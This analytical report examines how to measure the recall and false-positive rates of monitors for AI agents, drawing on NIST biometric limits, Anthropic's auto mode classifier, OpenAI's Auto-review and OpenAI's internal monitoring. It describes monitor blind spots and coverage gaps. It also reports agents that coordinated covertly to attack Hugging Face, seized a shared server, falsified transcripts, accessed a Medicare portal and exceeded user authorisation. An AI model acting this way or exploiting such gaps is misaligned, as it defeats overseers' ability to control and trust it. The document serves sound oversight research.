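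A monitor's recall applies only to the kinds of events that the tester counted. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If a prompt injection makes an agent leak data, the leak breaks the agent's rules but is not a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. Recall measured on prompt injections could therefore be a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch control incidents, and vice versa.

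NIST plans new recommendations on agents and on system monitoring. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* described a NIST report on a May workshop with more than 400 attendees. Participants warned that traditional monitoring of networks and devices may miss prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions.

### The limits for biometric sign-in

NIST does set error rates for biometric sign-in, which compares a fingerprint, face or iris with a stored reference and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Like an agent monitor, it produces a score, applies a threshold and makes two kinds of error. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) sets a limit for each kind of error and a third limit for attacks with fake biometrics.

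| Biometric measure | Error counted | Equivalent for an agent monitor | NIST's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | The system accepts an impostor who makes no effort to imitate the user | Miss rate for violations with no attempt at evasion | 1 in 10,000 or lower (required) |
| False non-match rate | The system rejects the real user | False-positive rate | Below 5% (recommended) |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | The system accepts a fake, such as a mask or a moulded fingerprint | Miss rate for deliberate evasion | Below 7% (recommended) |

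In the terms used for agent monitors, NIST requires a recall of at least 99.99% against people who try their own finger or face, which means missing at most 1 in 10,000. It recommends a recall above 93% against people who present a fake, so the tolerated miss rate is 700 times higher for fakes. NIST acknowledges the gap. One reason it gives for restricting biometrics is that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1 in 10,000 rate without disclosing how often its system accepts fakes.

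The first two limits are both needed because a system could meet one by rejecting everyone and the other by accepting everyone. NIST is stricter about false matches because a rejected user can usually try again or sign in another way. The same reasoning applies to an agent monitor that sends suspicious actions to a person for approval, as long as there aren't too many to review.

A system must also meet the false match rate limit for every demographic group at one fixed threshold, so it fails if it confuses members of one group too often, even if its average is excellent. For agent monitors, the nearest equivalent would be a limit for each type of violation. Suppose 90 of 100 test violations are attempts to read forbidden files and 10 are unauthorised payments. A monitor that catches every file violation but none of the payments has an overall recall of 90%, and would fail any limit set for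 payments alone.

NIST limits failed attempts as well as error rates. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system checks for fakes well enough, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with those checks, it must turn off biometric sign-in. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, an impostor who made 50 attempts would have at most a 0.5% chance of getting in.

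The limits on attempts protect much less against a good fake. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. Repeated attempts with the same mask are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure may be much lower, but NIST still allows biometrics only together with a physical device the user has. The Five Eyes agencies recommended containment out of the same caution, but without stating error rates as NIST does here.

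### Why biometric limits are possible

A limit on an error rate needs a fixed unit of trial. For biometrics, the unit is a comparison between one sample and one reference, which means much the same thing in a bank as in a hospital. Even this unit took work to define. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, gives the history of its test rules in *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024). A draft from October 2017 corrected the wording on transactions and attempts, because one transaction (a single effort to sign in) can contain several attempts. Agent monitoring has the same problem because one run can contain several actions, and there is no common rule for which of the two to count.

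Biometric testers also have reliable labels, because they know who each volunteer is and so which comparisons should match. Each volunteer can serve as an impostor for all the others. By the rule of three introduced earlier, testers need 30,000 impostor comparisons without an error to show with 95% confidence that a false match rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. A group of 246 people provides 30,135 different pairs. Pairs that share a person aren't fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of independent comparisons would give, but the test is still practical.

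An organisation testing an agent monitor has no similar way to multiply the violations it can test with. At 10 violations a day, it would need more than eight years to collect 30,000, even if it found every one. It could generate artificial violations much faster, but they might be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

Labels for agent actions are also less certain. Two competent reviewers may disagree on whether an agent that postponed a software update was acting within its instructions. If 2% of the "violations" in a test set are harmless actions, a monitor that judged every case correctly would have a measured recall of only 98%, so the test set could not be used to verify a recall of 99.99%.

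A more modest limit is still possible. To show that a monitor misses no more than 5% of violations, a tester would need to run it on 60 clear violations with no misses, or on a larger number with a few misses. Many organisations could assemble 60 clear cases of one type, such as an agent emailing customer records to an outside address.

The third ingredient is a standard test method. NIST requires suppliers to test biometric performance under an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, so they can't invent their own procedure. The FIDO Alliance's rules are more detailed and have changed as attacks and evidence have. A 2017 draft raised the number of test subjects for detecting fakes from 4 to 10. The revision history in the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) also records the addition of deepfake videos to the attacks testers must try.

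NIST can also change its numerical limits. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that NIST had tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved. Regulators may therefore not need to wait for a technology to mature before setting a limit.

### Fixed limits or compulsory disclosure

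People who oppose fixed limits for agent monitors can point to the variety of uses. Rao and colleagues list this variety as a barrier to common methods, and cite researchers who argue that decisions about oversight depend heavily on context. With agents, both the detector's task and the consequences of an error vary, whereas in biometrics the consequences of a wrong acceptance vary but the task hardly does.

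Opponents can also cite Goodhart's law, which workshop attendees raised. Under this law, a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to meet a target for it. Suppose a rule requires a recall of 95%, and a supplier's monitor catches 98% of crude violations and 50% of subtle ones. On a test set with 100 of each, its recall would be 74%. If the supplier instead chose 188 crude violations and 12 subtle ones, the same monitor would score about 95%. The supplier would pass without improving the monitor, and might stop working on subtle violations because they would have little effect on the result.

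Attendees mentioned a related danger called the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to find. A compulsory target could therefore draw effort towards violations that are easy to generate and label, such as forbidden commands, rather than harder ones, such as a plausible but unauthorised change to a contract.

Limiting only the monitor's error rates may also overlook how well staff handle its alerts. In 2026 CISA reported on simulated attacks against two organisations. According to a security specialist quoted in ITPro's *The perfect SOC*, both faced comparable attacks and produced similar alerts, but one lost the alerts "in a sea of noise". Its staff dismissed an alert triggered by the attackers as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the affected server. The other organisation quickly isolated the affected computers. If their detection software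 had the same recall, a recall requirement would not have distinguished between the two organisations.

These arguments, like the Five Eyes agencies' reasons for giving no figures, are weaker against a rule that makes each operator report its own rates. NIST already uses such a rule for intervals, which organisations fill in themselves in CA-7. Adding blanks for recall and for the false-positive rate at the same threshold would still let organisations choose different values, and would also reveal which operators had never measured either rate.

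If customers buy the monitor with the highest published recall, disclosure gives suppliers the same reason to choose easy test cases as a fixed limit would. The remedy is to require suppliers to describe the cases along with the rate. In the example above, a customer who saw that 188 of 200 violations were crude would know to discount the 95%. Many customers couldn't judge the description and would need an independent tester. Published figures from different test sets can't be compared directly either, so a standard test would be as valuable for disclosure as for fixed limits.

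Companies may object that the details are commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Rao and colleagues note that much relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to share it. The concern about attackers is strongest for examples of what a monitor misses, and an operator could show those to an auditor or regulator in confidence. An attacker would learn little from an overall recall of 80%, since they could already assume that the monitor misses something, but a customer who had assumed that it missed almost nothing may learn a lot.

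On balance, disclosure is the better rule for most agent monitors for now, because it doesn't require agreement on what every organisation needs. Fixed limits could follow for narrow tasks once they have a common test. Prompt injection in email is a plausible first candidate. A tester can plant hidden instructions in a known number of messages, count how many the monitor flags, and run ordinary messages through it to count false alarms. The result would apply only to instructions like those planted, much as NIST's 1 in 10,000 applies only to impostors who make no effort.

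## Claude Code's auto mode: measured error rates for a monitor of single actions

Anthropic has published error rates for an agent monitor and the number of cases behind each rate. The monitor is part of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests, and the constant prompts cause approval fatigue. Users can turn the requests off, but that removes the check. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, the monitor approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It is a classifier that consists of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed set of instructions.

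### Which actions the classifier judges

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits through version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

For each action, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results that tools return, because they may contain injected instructions. (A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.) Without the results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented a detail the user never gave, such as the ID in a request to cancel "job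 abc123".

The judgement has two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, answers yes or no without reasoning. If it does not flag the action, the action goes ahead. If it does, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if this second stage also flags it.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

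### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. An action is "overeager" if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Exfiltration means sending data out without permission.

| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
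| 52 real overeager actions | Violations allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Violations allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Requiring a second monitor to agree with the first can only lower the false-positive rate and recall or leave them unchanged. On the real tool calls, the reasoning stage cleared about 810 of 850 false flags, or 95%. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic attempts that the filter had caught. Clearing 95% of flags at random would have cleared about 95% of the violations too, so the reasoning stage clearly distinguishes violations from false flags.

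Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. If 1 action in 10,000 were overeager, the reasoning stage would prevent about 7,800 false blocks for each extra violation it let through. If 1 in 100 were, it would prevent fewer than 80.

### How much 52 violations can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is presumably nine misses, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The other two rates are much more certain, with intervals of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-positive rate and 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic attempts.

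Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Anthropic would need about 220 overeager actions to measure a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points. The company says its set of these actions is small because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged several passes over the same actions.

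When a monitor misses nothing, the rule of three used earlier gives the upper limit. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n violations is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Supporting a claim of 99% recall takes about 300 violations with no misses, and a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000. With one miss, the 99% claim takes about 470. Even if auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, its true miss rate could have been nearly 6%.

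A monitor also needs a recall well above 99% to pass the 300-case test reliably. One with a recall of exactly 99% would catch all 300 violations only about 5% of the time, and one with a recall of 99.9% would do so about 74% of the time.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts are independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.4%. But if the 10 attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%.

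The same test is also weak evidence about the classifier because auto mode had almost nothing left to block. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

### From single actions to whole runs

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, so even a false-positive rate of 0.4% can make at least one false block likely. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n harmless actions is 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ, which is about 55% for 200 actions. *Aegis OS* (2026), a proposal for managing coding agents' permissions, includes logs of real sessions that average about 540 tool calls. At that length, the chance would be about 89%.

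These percentages are probably too high, because errors within a run are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a company stores its files on a server that the classifier doesn't recognise as trusted. Every upload to it could trigger a false block, which would concentrate the errors in the runs that use that server. An agent that responds to a block by trying a similar command may be blocked again. At a rate of 0.4%, runs of 200 actions have 0.8 false blocks on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If each affected run had five, only 16% of runs would be affected.

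Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the payroll company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026, a figure that includes correct blocks. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, independent errors would produce that figure only if the classifier judged about 26 actions in a typical session. Gusto's sessions may be that short, its false-positive rate may be lower than Anthropic's, or its false blocks may cluster in some sessions.

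The conversion also depends on whether the 10,000 tool calls include the file reads and edits that skip the classifier, which Anthropic doesn't state. If they do, the 0.4% applies to every action in a run. If they don't, it applies only to the actions that the classifier judges, and a run of 200 actions would have fewer chances of a false block.

An operator could check for clustering by counting how often harmless runs reach the limit of three blocks in a row. If errors were independent, about one in 80,000 runs of 200 harmless actions would reach it. A higher rate would mean false blocks cluster and that some users are interrupted far more often than average.

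The miss rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. Suppose an agent attempts three violations in one run, and auto mode has an independent 17% chance of missing each. It would catch at least one in 99.5% of such runs, but all three in only 57%. The 99.5% figure is relevant to a monitor that halts a run at the first flag. Auto mode usually lets the agent continue after a block, so the 57% figure is a better guide to whether the user is safe.

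### Real and synthetic violations

Auto mode missed overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic exfiltration attempts. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sets differ in the kind of violation as well as its source, so the gap doesn't measure how much easier synthetic cases are to catch.

Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. Consent is seldom in doubt when an agent tries to send a password to an unknown website. Pooling the two sets gives a miss rate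 of 6.3%, which mostly reflects Anthropic's decision to generate 1,000 exfiltration attempts rather than 50.

The 52 real actions aren't a random sample of violations either. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out every violation that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used a set of real overeager actions, apparently the same one, to tune the fast filter, so the filter could do worse on new cases. The actions came from the models Anthropic's employees were using at the time, and a later model may overreach in ways that none of the 52 represent.

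Still, Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and for ordinary overreach it is a better guide than the 5.7% because it comes from actions the agent attempted while doing real work, which nobody designed to be easy or hard to catch.

Auto mode did far worse on a test designed to be hard. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests whose exact scope was unclear, such as cancelling old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

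The classifier missed some violations because it never checks edits to files inside the project folder, and 51 of the 142 violations were edits of this kind. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent deleted the job from a list in a file. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the 91 violations it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked.

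Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test environment may also exaggerate the coverage gap, since deleting a line from a project file wouldn't usually cancel a job on a real cluster. The test does establish that neither of Anthropic's rates is a fixed property of the classifier, and the false-positive rate was about 80 times higher with less clear requests.

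Unlike real cases, synthetic ones let a tester change a single feature and hold everything else constant. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command, but a tool that does no harm. They ran auto mode's rules and two-stage design with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's version. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked 3.9% of the safe twins.

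A classifier that reads only the command has little information for telling the two cases apart, because the command is identical in both. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a check that runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and reports what changed. With the same agent and the same model as judge, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins wrongly blocked fell to 2.0%. The added information lowered both error rates, which moving a threshold could not have done.

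### Later figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn permission requests off, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It warned against replacing careful human review with auto mode "on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement describes an experiment testing how carefully people review. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

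The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, so the 13.6% may be too low. The 89% applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the sample is effectively much smaller than 1,053.

The counts also show that auto mode and the testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of these commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

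Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". It published no new false-positive rate with this result, which makes the improvement hard to judge.

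OpenAI has published figures for both kinds of error in a similar system, and they can be compared with Anthropic's (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach. A second agent, called Auto-review, approves or rejects Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox.

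| | Anthropic's auto mode, March 2026 | OpenAI's Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | About 0.9% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions |
| Miss rate, overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases, number not stated |
| Miss rate, attacks or data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections, number not stated |

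OpenAI's two false-positive rates for Auto-review describe the same performance with different denominators. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review judged the other 720. It rejected seven, which is about 1% of the actions it judged and 0.07% of the total. Compared with auto mode, Auto-review looks twice as bad on the first rate and almost six times as good on the second. The rates also depend on the assumption that an action is harmless if a user approved it, which is doubtful when users approve nearly everything.

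The miss rates are no easier to compare. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's traffic, and nobody can calculate a confidence interval without the number of cases. The miss rate also depends on which categories are included. The 0.7% covers injections that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. Including deletions and data tampering raised the rate to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

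These recall figures exclude the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there that Auto-review would never check.

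## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: estimating what a monitor misses

Auto-review judges only the actions that leave Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring of agents inside the company had a similar gap, with worse consequences. Its employees use agents to write code, and its researchers run many more while training and testing new models. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking one of those tests, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

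### What OpenAI monitors, and how soon it reacts

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's earlier monitoring and the system that replaced it. The earlier system focused on staff use of the company's most capable models and on large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published eight days later, describes a narrower focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads".

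In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity on every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

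OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI requires it for all internal use with tools. In September, the company added similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The August post gives a coverage rule, a response time and a cost, but no recall or false-positive rate. The response time, like AWS's goal of isolating an agent within minutes of detection, excludes any delay before the system flags a concern.

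### Four ways to estimate recall

Reviewers normally label only the runs that a monitor flags, so an operator has to estimate its misses indirectly.

| Method | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of unflagged runs | Misses found × (unflagged runs ÷ runs reviewed) | Reviewers recognise a violation when they read one |
| Review weighted towards suspicious scores | Each miss found counts as 1 ÷ its chance of selection | Every unflagged run has a known chance of selection above zero, and reviewers recognise violations |
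| Planted test violations | Planted violations flagged ÷ planted violations | Planted violations are as hard to catch as real ones |
| Comparison with a second source | Share of the second source's violations that the monitor had flagged | The two sources notice violations independently |

In the earlier example, an operator has 100,000 runs a day, and its monitor catches nine violations a day and misses one. The missed violation is among about 99,000 unflagged runs. If staff review 1,000 of these at random each day, they will find a miss about once every 99 days. At five minutes a run, finding one takes more than 8,000 hours of reading.

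The answer would also be very uncertain. Finding one miss in 99 days gives a best estimate of one missed violation a day, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 a day, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to almost 100%. If staff found nothing in the first 30 days, the upper limit by the rule of three would still be about 10 misses a day, which would put recall below 50%. If reviewers wrongly judged 1 harmless run in 10,000 to be a violation, they would report about ten false misses for each real one. Random review finds misses sooner when the monitor is bad. Birch's monitor missed eight violations a day, so the same effort would find one about every 12 days.

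Weighted review uses the monitor's scores to decide which runs staff read. Suppose that each day the 2,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores contain 0.6 misses on average, and the other 97,000 contain 0.4. Staff who read 900 of the high-scoring runs and 100 of the others each day would find a miss about every four days. To correct for the uneven sampling, they would count each miss from the high-scoring runs as 2.2 misses and each miss from the others as 970.

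The weight of 970 makes the estimate unstable. Over 99 days, staff would probably find about 27 misses in the suspicious group and none in the rest, and would estimate recall at 94%. A single miss found in the rest would add almost 10 misses a day to the estimate and lower estimated recall to about 46%. Weighted review counts near misses efficiently, but it can't reveal much about violations that the monitor scores very low, which may be the ones an operator most needs to know about.

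A tester who plants violations doesn't have to search for them. If an operator planted one a day for 99 days and the monitor flagged 89, estimated recall would be 90%, with an interval from about 82% to 94%. This estimate is far more precise than one from random review and requires a tiny fraction of the reading. But the interval doesn't account for the possibility that planted violations are easier to catch than real ones.

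OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar test. A model built for very long tasks had repeatedly acted outside its limits during internal use, so OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run instead of single actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

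OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases or the share caught, so nobody can calculate recall from this test. The replayed model didn't always repeat its original misconduct, and the set contained only failures that someone had already noticed, much like Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the agent tried and failed to access other employees' computing jobs, and OpenAI could find no good reason for the attempt. A stricter judge might have rated it as serious.

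Comparing two sources of reports gives an estimate of recall without a search or planted cases. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose staff report 20 violations they noticed in their own work, and the monitor had flagged 18 of them. Estimated recall is then 90%, with an interval from about 70% to 97%. If the monitor flagged 180 real violations over the same period, the operator can infer that about 200 took place and that both staff and the monitor missed about 18 of them.

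This estimate is too high if staff mostly notice obvious violations, which the monitor is also more likely to flag. Suppose 100 of the 200 violations are obvious and 100 are subtle. The monitor flags 95 of the obvious ones and 45 of the subtle ones, so its real recall is 70%. Staff notice 18 obvious violations and two subtle ones. On average, the monitor would have flagged 18 of those 20, so the operator would report a recall of 90%.

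Anthropic's study of paid testers shows the same bias in real data. Auto mode blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that the testers refused, but only 89% of all dangerous commands. Employee reports can have the opposite bias. Employees may not report a violation if they know the monitor has already flagged it, so their reports will contain too many of the monitor's misses.

### When violations cluster outside coverage

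An operator who samples or plants violations only in monitored activity learns nothing about the rest. Overall recall is coverage times recall on monitored activity, which gave 72% in the earlier example (80% × 90%).

If violations are not equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, coverage has to mean the share of violations that occur in monitored activity. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of activity and catches 90% of the violations there, but violations are five times as common in the other 20%. Only 44% of violations then occur in monitored activity, and overall recall falls to 40%, although the operator can still truthfully report 80% coverage of activity and 90% recall.

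Staff reports and outside complaints can reveal violations the monitor doesn't cover, so they are worth collecting even if they give a biased estimate of recall.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

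Even a very poor monitor would probably have noticed an event of this size if it had read all 700 runs. With an independent 1% chance of flagging each run, it would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing them all. The real chance would have been higher, because the agents were working together and their runs weren't independent, but the calculation suggests that the main problem was coverage. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered highest-risk, and the attack came from elsewhere.

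In hindsight, ExploitGym was an obvious place to expect violations, because the models ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers and many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 include 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The research systems weren't entirely unwatched, however. Ordinary security tools and staff produced several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report.

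| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first command on Hugging Face's systems |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent use a message board, and sees forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity, and staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software server | 6 before |
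| 11 July | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security tool flags other activity by agents inside OpenAI | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 after |

The detection delay depends on which events mark its start and end. Nine days passed between the first command on Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's discovery of the connection. But the violations began much earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

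The 27 June alert would count as a success in a recall calculation because the tool flagged real misconduct. Responders traced the misconduct to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the outage in July, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed cyber evaluations within two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

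To estimate how many violations it stops, an operator therefore has to include the share of correct flags that staff act on. If that share is 75%, the monitor with 80% coverage and 90% recall leads to action on only 54% of violations. OpenAI's new rule addresses this weakness by requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the flag is false. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, and without a false-positive rate, outsiders can't judge how much harmless research it will interrupt.

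A faster response would also have helped on 19 July. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert, and by then agents had extended their control over the company's own systems. Under the new rule, staff would have had to clear the flag or pause the activity within 30 minutes of being paged.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because hundreds of agents were involved and many wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, so the claim resembles a test on a case the designer has already seen. The claim also concerns only one incident, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false pages the same settings would have produced in ordinary research. METR did not check the claim because verifying OpenAI's report was outside the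 scope of its investigation.

METR's work also shows how hard it is to establish what happened in past runs. Its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and there was so much to read that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders read. Both findings could be correct if they concern different records. Still, anyone who reviews unflagged runs to estimate recall needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

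### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover an earlier violation. On 18 June, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI said it found no evidence that the data included patient records. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from government documents. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal.

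Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports a total delay of 84 days. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and the other 29 before it told anyone in Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, attributed the second to a decision to gather more facts first. He told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information".

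We can't tell from the delay alone whether a monitor at OpenAI read the run and passed it (a recall problem) or no monitor read it (a coverage problem). An incident report should specify which happened, because OpenAI would fix a recall problem by improving the monitor and a coverage problem by monitoring more runs.

OpenAI found the access during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review now goes back to November 2025. Such a search is possible only if the operator has kept its logs, and a company that deleted them after 30 days would have had no record of the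 June access by August.

A recall figure also needs a deadline, because a late discovery turns a miss into a detection. The Medicare access was a miss in June and a detection in August. Suppose a company's agents commit 10 violations, and it finds six within an hour, two more within two months and never finds the last two. Its recall is 60% within an hour and 80% within two months. The median delay among the eight it found is under an hour, but that figure excludes the two violations nobody discovered.

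OpenAI could use the review to estimate the recall of its live monitoring. For each violation the review found, it could check whether a monitor had covered the run and whether one had flagged it within a day. The share flagged would estimate overall one-day recall, and the share covered would show how much of the shortfall came from runs that no monitor covered. This estimate of recall would probably be too high, because OpenAI's models carry out the review and may miss the same subtle cases as its monitors. But it would rest on far more cases than a handful of public incidents.

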